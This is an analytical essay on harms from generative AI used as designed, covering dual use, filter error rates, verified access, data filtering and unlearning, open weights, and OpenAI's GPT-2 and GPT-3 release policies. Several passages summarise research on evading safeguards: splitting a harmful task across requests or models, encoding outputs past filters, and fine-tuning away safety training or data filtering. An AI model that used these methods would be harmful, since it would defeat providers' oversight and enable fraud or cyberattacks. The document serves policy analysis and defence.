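# Harm from generative AI that works as intended: access control, usage policies and content provenance

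## What dual use means for generative models

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound, video or software code after training on a very large number of existing examples. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers build one. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, sometimes hundreds of billions, called parameters or weights. During training, the network predicts, for example, the next word of a document, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to bring later predictions closer to the real text. After enough rounds, the network can produce documents that nobody has written before. A second step, fine-tuning, takes much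 less computation and continues the training on a small set of examples chosen for a purpose such as following instructions.

Training of this sort does not fit the model to a particular task. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) contrast generative models with predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. The developer of a loan-scoring model knows its purpose, trains it on past cases with known outcomes and can test it on others. A generative model can write a children's story, draft a contract or debug a program, and each use carries a different risk: unsuitable material for a child, a breach of a client's confidence, a security hole in the code. Its developer cannot list all its uses, good or bad, before release.

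### Dual use

The older meaning of "dual use" concerns civil and military applications. Under US export rules, a dual-use item has both civil uses and military, terrorist or weapons-related ones. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, distinguish this from a second meaning, which developed in biology and concerns benefit and harm. In 2005, scientists published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. They argued that the work would help against future pandemics, but other researchers disputed whether such a benefit was worth the danger, a dilemma that can arise without any military involvement.

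Taken loosely, the second meaning covers almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which every household needs and which features in at least half of knife crimes, though hardly anyone would hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest keeping the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Generative models have a fair claim to it on grounds of volume alone: in 2023, according to Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, 750 words from one of OpenAI's models cost a fifth of a cent. American standards-setters use the term for AI too, as in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary draft guidance that was open for comment until March 2025. (A foundation model is a general model that others adapt.)

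A generative model's capability is dual use when the same function serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Voice cloning is a simple example. A patient who is about to lose the power of speech can record some sentences and later type words for a synthetic copy of that voice to speak aloud. A fraudster can do the same with a recording of a company director, and the likeness the patient wants is what deceives the victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence up to December 2025, cites executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

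Finding software flaws is also dual use. A model can help a security team find and repair weak points in its code, or help an intruder exploit them. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. They leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a defender who keeps finding and patching flaws could eventually become invulnerable, but only if flawless code is possible.

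The two uses can be even harder to tell apart when the text is meant to persuade. A health department may want a vaccination message in ten languages and in a tone that suits each group of readers. The people behind an influence operation, meaning a covert or deceptive effort to sway an audience's opinions, want much the same service. Tech Policy Press' *Content Warfare* mentions nearly a thousand covert Russia-affiliated accounts on the social network X that used generative AI for propaganda about the war in Ukraine. Goldstein and colleagues observe that a propagandist could use even a model that produced only true statements, by choosing which context to include and inventing an author.

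### Failure, misuse and accumulated harm

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a working system to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence, and they concede that people will disagree about what counts as harmful. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, also exclude malfunctions that nobody intended, but they count attacks on AI systems as misuse. They collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In most, people used easily available functions that demand little expertise, often to imitate a real person or fabricate evidence. The press favours visible, dramatic cases, so the sample probably misses covert operations and small harms, and it cannot show how common misuse is.

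Harm from a system that fails is different. When a chatbot invents a legal precedent or gives wrong medical advice, it harms a user who wanted a correct answer. The developer also wants the answer to be correct, so a better model helps them both. A fraudster's voice clone already works, and a better one only makes the fraud easier.

Harm can also build up from many ordinary uses, none of them wrong in itself. Bengio and colleagues call such risks systemic. They cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. These harms have no culprit to exclude or output to block. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts misuse and crime among the most pressing current concerns, and describes the effects on employment and education as accumulating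 gradually.

The border between legitimate use and misuse is not sharp. Marchal and colleagues found new forms of political outreach and self-promotion that were neither plainly malicious nor against the tools' rules, yet made authentic and deceptive communication harder to tell apart. A single campaign message of this kind is hard to call misuse, but many of them might still leave voters less sure who they are hearing from.

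### From capability to harm

A capability does harm only when someone obtains and uses it, and the result usually has to reach someone else. Goldstein and colleagues divide this process into stages for influence operations. A propagandist needs a model that can write convincing text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience open to persuasion. A developer, platform or government can intervene at each stage. Their scheme has no separate stage for producing the output, but adding one is useful because a provider can give a user access and still refuse a particular request.

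| Stage | Examples of what can be done there | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Leave sexual or violent images out of the training data | Other developers may not do the same |
| Granting access | Access tiers, identity checks | No effect on models that are already public |
| Generating the output | Filters that enforce a usage policy; marking of the output | Users can rephrase a request or split it into steps |
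| Spreading it | Platforms look for marks and remove fake accounts | Some platforms will not take part |
| The audience's response | Visible labels, media literacy | People may come to distrust genuine content as well |

Access tiers, which are levels of permission that set what each class of user can reach, belong at the second stage. Verified access, which the companies call "trusted access", means that the provider checks a person's or organisation's identity and purpose before opening a tier to them. A usage policy, which is a set of rules on what a model may be used for, is harder to assign to one stage. It binds the user through a contract or licence at access, but the provider mostly enforces it later, by blocking outputs or closing accounts.

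Provenance, meaning information about where content came from and how it was changed, spans the last three stages. A generator can put a watermark in the content or attach a signed record to the file, a platform can check for either one, and a reader may then see a label. Here, marking refers to the signal for machines, and labelling refers to the notice for people. Neither helps much when content is harmful regardless of what people believe about its origin. For example, a sexual image of a real person, made without their consent, causes harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic.

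Intervening early by restricting a capability affects everyone who wants to use it, and may reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They accept such restrictions where the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can be targeted. Otherwise they would look to later interventions that limit the harm or punish the person responsible.

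Some scholars object to drawing a path at all. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that harm arises from a whole social system and that a chain starting from the model draws attention to the wrong place. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, after which the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. This is a good reason not to treat the model as the natural place to act. But listing the stages also shows who can act at each one, and the last two take place mostly outside the AI company.

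### Hosted models and open weights

A developer's control over how a model is used after release depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. People use it through an app, or customers' software sends it requests through a programming interface (an API), and they receive only its answers. Since every request passes through the provider's systems, the provider can log it, refuse it, close the account that sent it or change the safeguards for all users at once.

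With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify the model outside the developer's control. Users can therefore remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that removing a few lines of code was enough to disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning can also undo safety training. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see who is breaking it. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. A site that distributes models can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but copies on other people's disks remain.

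There are still good reasons to want open weights. They let a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, researchers examine the model directly, and a small team adapt it to a language that large companies neglect. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that gap holds, restricting a hosted capability mostly delays wider access to it, perhaps long enough for defenders to patch the vulnerabilities it would expose.

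### Classifiers and rare events

Providers of hosted models rely on classifiers for much of their enforcement. A classifier is a separate model that sorts items into categories, in this case allowed and blocked. It can check the request before the main model answers, or the answer before the user receives it. It typically gives each item a score, and the system blocks items that score above a threshold the provider chooses.

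A content filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 once refused a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, with a notice that the request might break the content policy. A false negative is a harmful item that it passes, such as one piece of a harmful task that looks innocent by itself. Lowering the filter's threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. A detector of machine-made content produces a false positive when it flags an unmarked item and a false negative when it passes a marked one.

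Some requests cannot be classified correctly from their wording alone. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans against biological threats, which could come from a student, a civil defence planner or an attacker. Better analysis of the text will not show which of them is asking, and this is much of the reason to check who the user is.

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of all items that really are harmful, is very low. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so slightly under 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

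In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of harmful items caught and *f* the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, the share of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In this example, *f* would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, roughly the base rate, for half the alarms to be real. Catching the one missed request would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. But if the base rate were one harmful request in ten, about 92% of the same classifier's alarms would be real.

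A second check on the flagged requests helps for the same reason, since about 1 in 100 of them is now harmful. If it had the same error rates as the first check, and its errors were unrelated to the first check's, it would leave 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. The real gain would probably be smaller, because similar classifiers tend to misjudge the same requests. If a provider skipped the second check and closed an account at every alarm, it would shut out about a hundred innocent users for every guilty one, assuming each request came from a different person.

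## Why correcting errors does not remove the harm

An error occurs when a system does something other than what its makers intended. Once they find the cause, they can usually correct the error or at least reduce it. But when a fraudster asks a language model for a courteous letter in the style of a bank and the model writes one, there is no error to correct. The model is meant to write courteous letters, and the next version will write better ones.

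Harm from products that do not work is much more familiar. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reviewed a repository of over 800 AI incidents and controversies and selected 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed. In one well-known failure, Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One man accused of fraud had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Some failures come from attempting the impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others come from bad engineering, conditions the designers had not foreseen, or sellers' exaggerated claims.

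Raji and colleagues argue that existing US law already applies to such products. Regulators can go to court to stop deceptive sales, and a buyer can sue under the implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Product liability was less settled, since defective software had never led to a verdict. Little of this helps the person who received the bank letter, because the model was fit for its ordinary purpose and its seller deceived nobody about what it could do.

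They also warn that fears of misuse often assume a system works, when many do not. That was a fair caution about language models in 2022, but it is less relevant now that cloned voices usually fool listeners.

A developer could try to redefine misuse as error by adding to the specification that the model should not write letters for fraudsters. The bank letter would then count as a mistake, but only because of a fact about the person asking, and further training on requests will not help if the requests do not contain that fact. Some misuse does depend on a malfunction, as when a user gets a model to comply with a request it should have refused, and developers can work on that. Misuse that occurs even when every refusal works as designed is harder to address.

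### What the text leaves out

Phishing emails trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that they are just regular emails. The message may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

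*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that most requests fall in a grey zone, where the same answer may be harmless or harmful depending on who wants it and why. Models with safety training infer this context from the request, but an attacker controls what the request says. Wybitul proposes that providers check users' credentials, such as an affiliation with a research institute, which is the idea behind the verified access of 2026.

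Suppose a provider receives a million requests of one type, 100 of them malicious, and its content filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks 95 malicious requests and 49,995 legitimate ones. If each request comes from a different person, the filter blocks about 526 legitimate users for every malicious user it blocks.

Even this filter only works because the two groups write somewhat differently. If they write identical requests, it cannot separate them at all: any rule that stops 95% of one group stops 95% of the other. More precisely, let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a malicious user writes text *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a legitimate user does. If a filter stops a share *s* of malicious requests and a share *f* of legitimate ones, then

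*s* − *f* ≤ ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The right-hand side is 0 when both groups write the same things equally often and 1 when they never write the same thing. A filter with rates of 95% and 5% needs a difference of at least 0.90. A cleverer classifier can get closer to the limit but not past it, and malicious users can lower the limit by copying everyone else's wording.

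This limit does not apply to information about the user, which comes from outside the text. Suppose the provider also checks users' identities and purposes. In this invented example, 90% of legitimate requests come from users who pass, as do 10% of malicious requests, because some attackers use stolen credentials or have a real job in a laboratory. About 1 in 90,000 requests from verified users is then malicious, compared with about 1 in 1,100 from everyone else. The provider can now filter only the requests from unverified users, or refuse all of them when the wording does not help tell malicious requests from legitimate ones.

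| Rule | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Legitimate refused per malicious stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter everyone | 95 | 49,995 | 526 |
| Filter only unverified users | about 86 | about 5,000 | 58 |
| Identical wording: refuse all unverified users | 90 | 99,990 | 1,111 |
| Identical wording, no knowledge of users: refuse everyone | 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Checking users cuts wrongful refusals by a factor of ten in either case. Some remain, and the check does not stop the ten malicious requests from people who passed it.

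Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is much easier to judge whether an account has broken the rules from a history of hundreds of queries than to judge each query as it arrives. An analyst may also be able to work back from a real attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used a model's output. But these judgements often come after the harm.

### The trade-off between use and misuse

Whether 526 refusals are too many depends on what is at stake. Anderljung and Hazell put their Misuse-Use Tradeoff into a formula, the product of a "value ratio" and a "targetedness ratio". The value ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the uses:

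(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use).

The targetedness ratio compares what the restriction does to each:

(share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use).

(Their verbal definition of targetedness inverts the fraction, but the equation is the version that fits their argument.) If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it sacrifices.

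In the example, there is one misuse for every 9,999 legitimate uses, and the filter is 19 times as likely to block a misuse as a legitimate use. If every refusal prevents the use altogether, the filter breaks even when the average misuse does 526 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. The table's last column gives this break-even point for each rule. A single deceptive marketing email would probably not reach it, but help with a pathogen could exceed it many times over, so a rule that would be absurd for email may be sensible for some parts of virology.

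The terms in the formula are hard to estimate. Nobody knows how many malicious requests a provider receives, and the value of legitimate use includes effects on third parties. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of academics who lose access to a model and can no longer examine it for faults. Restricting misuse can also benefit third parties. They cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it, which would make email far less useful to everyone. Spam is a more favorable case for filtering than most, because it is common and a mail provider can check the sender and the links as well as the words.

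### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

A person can also split a task across several requests, each of which may be something the provider ought to allow. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes how a malicious program can consist of functions that all have innocent uses. A user could request the functions in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. This takes some knowledge of how the parts fit together, so it helps a skilled attacker more than a novice, although the model might also supply the plan.

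Glukhov and colleagues also give two theoretical reasons why a provider cannot rely on judging outputs by their meaning. One is Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour is permitted. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, not to real ones, but checking what a program does is also hard in practice.

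Their other result covers outputs of limited length. Suppose a model will put its answers into any code the user describes, and the provider cannot know which codes the user can read. For any set of permitted outputs, there is an equally large set of forbidden ones and a code that turns each forbidden output into a permitted one. Any innocent-looking output might therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, so the provider has to allow everything or nothing. This worst-case result assumes that the model applies the code without errors, and it doesn't estimate how often people would use this method. They conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where access controls and monitoring of users reduce risks that nobody can eliminate.

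Splitting a task becomes more effective when the parts go to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with 100 programming tasks and three possible security flaws for each. The goal was to produce a working program containing the chosen flaw, which an attacker could then slip into shared software. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, nearly always refused and never succeeded. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with open weights, usually complied but succeeded only about 3% of the time. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama then added the flaw, the success rate was 43%.

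That pair showed the largest gain. The success rate of Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, rose only from 25% by itself to 31% with Opus. The tasks were synthetic, and GPT-4 judged the results instead of security experts. All these models are long out of date, but success generally rose with the strength of either model in the pair, so newer models are unlikely to have reduced the problem.

In the successful attempts, Opus did nothing wrong. It supplied secure code on request, and a better-behaved version would do the same. Its provider could review the whole account and find only ordinary programming, because the malicious step took place on another machine.

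### Removing the capability

If a provider cannot tell who is asking, a developer might instead build a model that cannot do the dangerous thing for anyone. One method is to filter the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of what it knows. Another is unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it loses a particular skill or body of knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. Their strong filter removed any document with two or more terms from a list based on papers about dual-use biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, a weaker version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and kept roughly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation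 for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored near chance on a biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. To see whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. They report that the models resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. However, the models could still answer a question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A further safeguard helped with that, but no safeguard they tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

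Removing individual tokens from training data is more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token filtering also did less damage to related knowledge such as biology.

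Because the experiment filtered out medicine, it also shows unusually clearly what legitimate users lose. The filtered model's answers to common health questions were ten times less correct, and it did about as well as guessing on medical exams. The experiment was designed to produce this result, but a patient would not consider it a safety feature. It is also hard to decide how much material to remove along with a subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak filter, which removes only biology articles, with a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. A developer worried about what the weak filter misses may choose the strict one and lose useful knowledge in those other fields.

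Filtering holds up less well when the attacker has the data that was filtered out. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences much as text models learn from words. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this made predictions about mutations noticeably worse on average for viral proteins but not for other proteins, though one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the performance for $47 to $79 of computing time.

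Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and they think less than $100 is enough to undo that paper's filter. O'Brien and colleagues, however, describe their models as still resistant after such a run. An attacker would also need a suitable dataset and some skill in machine learning, which may be harder to get than the money.

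Resistance also depends on how researchers measure it. *DETER* (2026) adds a step that actively suppresses a subject during pretraining, again with medicine as the stand-in. Its largest filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered one at predicting such text. Suppression raised this about twentyfold, to 2.09 million, which is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though that experiment tested a different subject with exam-style questions.

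Unlearning has a poorer record. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that retraining could recover over 88% of the knowledge that unlearning methods had supposedly removed. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters and found none that removed one skill, survived an attack and also left neighbouring skills intact.

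The main experiment on skills tried to remove a model's ability to write programs in Perl, an older programming language. Gentle edits to a single layer of the model removed much of the ability without much damage elsewhere, but fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of what was lost. Broader edits were hard to stop in time. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. Other runs damaged the model's ability to write Bash, a different language, before its Perl ability had fallen as far as intended.

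Unlearning sometimes only appears to remove knowledge from a model. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut the rate at which a small model complied with hazardous requests by 91%, but the model's score on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The model had mostly learned to refuse, and an attacker with the weights can train refusal away. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also points out that standard tests can miss severe losses in safe subjects close to the target, because they check knowledge far from it.

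These experiments mostly use small models and harmless stand-ins, and better methods may follow. But even perfect removal would take the capability from vaccine researchers and attackers alike. It would not correct errors, and in the formula it is no better targeted than refusing everyone. With open weights, it may be worse than refusing everyone if a determined attacker restores the capability and most legitimate users do not.

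Removing a capability is more useful when the provider can restore it for some users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model with small add-on modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training, text on each subject always updated its own module and only sometimes updated the shared part of the model. Switching a module off left a model much like one trained without data on that subject, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Training one modular model took a fifth as much compute as training five separate models on filtered data. A provider could then switch on the virology module for virologists, but it would still have to find out which users are virologists. The method also controls access only while the provider keeps the removable modules to itself.

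### How far the objections reach

Some outputs have no legitimate use, so the argument from missing context does not apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they say is wrong whoever asks for it and which models should refuse to produce. Anderljung and Hazell add that some whole systems would be better if they did not exist, such as apps built to undress people in photographs. A developer can treat any such output as an error and work to eliminate it. Filters will still make mistakes, but better classifiers reduce them, and a wrongful refusal does little harm compared with the output it is meant to prevent.

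Fewer outputs can be identified as harmful without knowing their context than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor originally gave non-consensual intimate images, which the EU now bans, as an example, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to refuse all nude images. That policy treats the lost legitimate uses as unimportant, and few people would say the same about refusing to write any email.

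Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because a model lacks the context to recognise misuse, the main defences belong downstream, where attackers use what the model has produced. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. This argument accepts that improving the model will not remove the harm, and it is a strong argument against expecting the developer to prevent everything. It is weaker where little can be done downstream. A scanner can quarantine an email, but there is no equivalent for a released toxin. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that the best place to intervene varies and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also see an advantage in hosted models, whose providers can monitor queries, and they admit that downstream defences place a heavy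 burden on the rest of society.

Another doubt is whether the model adds any risk. If a fraudster could write the same letter unaided or find a template online, blocking the request prevents very little. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define "marginal risk" as the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology. Under their six-step framework, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an assessor specifies the threat, identifies the risk and the defences that exist without open models, provides evidence of the risk the release adds, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research at the time to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks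 and bioweapons.

Marginal risk does not affect the intended-function argument, but it can change the calculation considerably. In the example, suppose four out of five blocked attackers get what they want from another model, while every legitimate user who is refused gives up. The filter then prevents a fifth as much harm, and the break-even point rises from 526 to about 2,600. Marginal risk also varies by type of misuse and over time. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. AI agents are now good at finding vulnerabilities, so the judgement about software needs revisiting.

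*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests gathering evidence about misuse by asking whether a system can do the harmful thing even once, then how well and cheaply it does so compared with other methods, and finally whether anyone uses it that way. Testers can often find out before release whether a harmful use is possible. Actual use is harder to establish because people who misuse a system try to hide it, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety.

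The best reason not to restrict these capabilities too readily may be that defenders benefit from them too. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because the maker can issue a patch, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research.

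A tool that finds software flaws also helps people repair them, so restricting it may leave everyone less secure. Voice cloning does much less to help potential fraud victims protect themselves. A bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but no similar fix can keep a grandparent from mistaking a cloned voice for a relative's. Even with software, a repair takes time to write and longer to install, and an attacker who gets the tool on the same day as the defender may need only one system that hasn't been updated.

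## 2019 to 2024: staged release, gated services and downloadable models

Delaying a model's release can give defenders time. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing.

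OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In May 2019, OpenAI named its method "staged release". It would publish a family of models, smallest first, and assess the effects after each stage.

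| 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

Selected partners received the larger versions early. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the staged release and the accompanying research. Of the four partner institutions, Cornell studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

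The Cornell team recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the first round had 125 people per version. They read either a *New York Times* story about North Korea or a text that GPT-2 had continued from two sentences. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. A person had chosen the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

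Readers also scored the text for credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. The team had surveyed readers of the three versions on different dates, so some of the differences in score may come from who answered.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The base rate is again the reason for needing such high accuracy. If one article in a hundred is synthetic, a detector with 95% accuracy is right about only 16% of the articles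 it flags, compared with 91% for a detector with 99.9% accuracy.

Staged release also depended on what other developers did. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their news-writing model, GROVER, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model. But also in August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By November, larger models were public. OpenAI finished its release schedule anyway, to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

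OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no cases of it. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it expected more misuse once such models wrote more reliably. The nine months of staged release are therefore weak evidence on whether staging prevents harm. The model was not very useful to criminals, and anyone determined to have the full version could get a copy after August. The delay did lead to some research on detection and persuasion that might not have happened otherwise.

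*Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the term's meaning loosened once companies stopped publishing their best models' weights. It might now mean offering a weaker version first, admitting a few users first, or leaving out features such as fine-tuning at the start. The post suggests that staging may add little when each new model is only slightly better than the last and the company tests and monitors well, but says no company yet seemed to do all of that very well.

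### GPT-3 and the review of applications

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API and did not publish its weights. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and a hosted service made it easier to respond to misuse.

The service opened as a private beta, and developers had to request access and wait. Those admitted could experiment, but they needed a second approval, the production review, before releasing an application to the public. Reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it, how the developer would handle misuse, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of any text they liked, especially easy to misuse. Developers could make an application safer by limiting its topics or output length, or by having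 a person check the outputs.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how OpenAI sorted the possible uses of GPT-3. OpenAI generally considered some uses safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, including social media posts. It did not want chatbots that would talk about anything, but would probably allow one that answered only mathematics questions. To build the mathematics chatbot, a developer could put a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss politics, and hope that GPT-3 would continue the pattern.

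OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were running and the service was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Staff could assess each application but could not read all that text. That November, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, citing better safeguards, and kept the production review. It also banned adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish acceptable material from harmful material.

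OpenAI dropped the review itself a year later. From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval before launching, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). A notice that a developer quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* said that automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively, with less "up-front friction for developers". OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, from March 2023, also attributed the change to improved automated monitoring, but gave no figures on misuse before and after it. The company told TechCrunch (2023), in *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, that it had approved the "overwhelming majority" of applications under the review.

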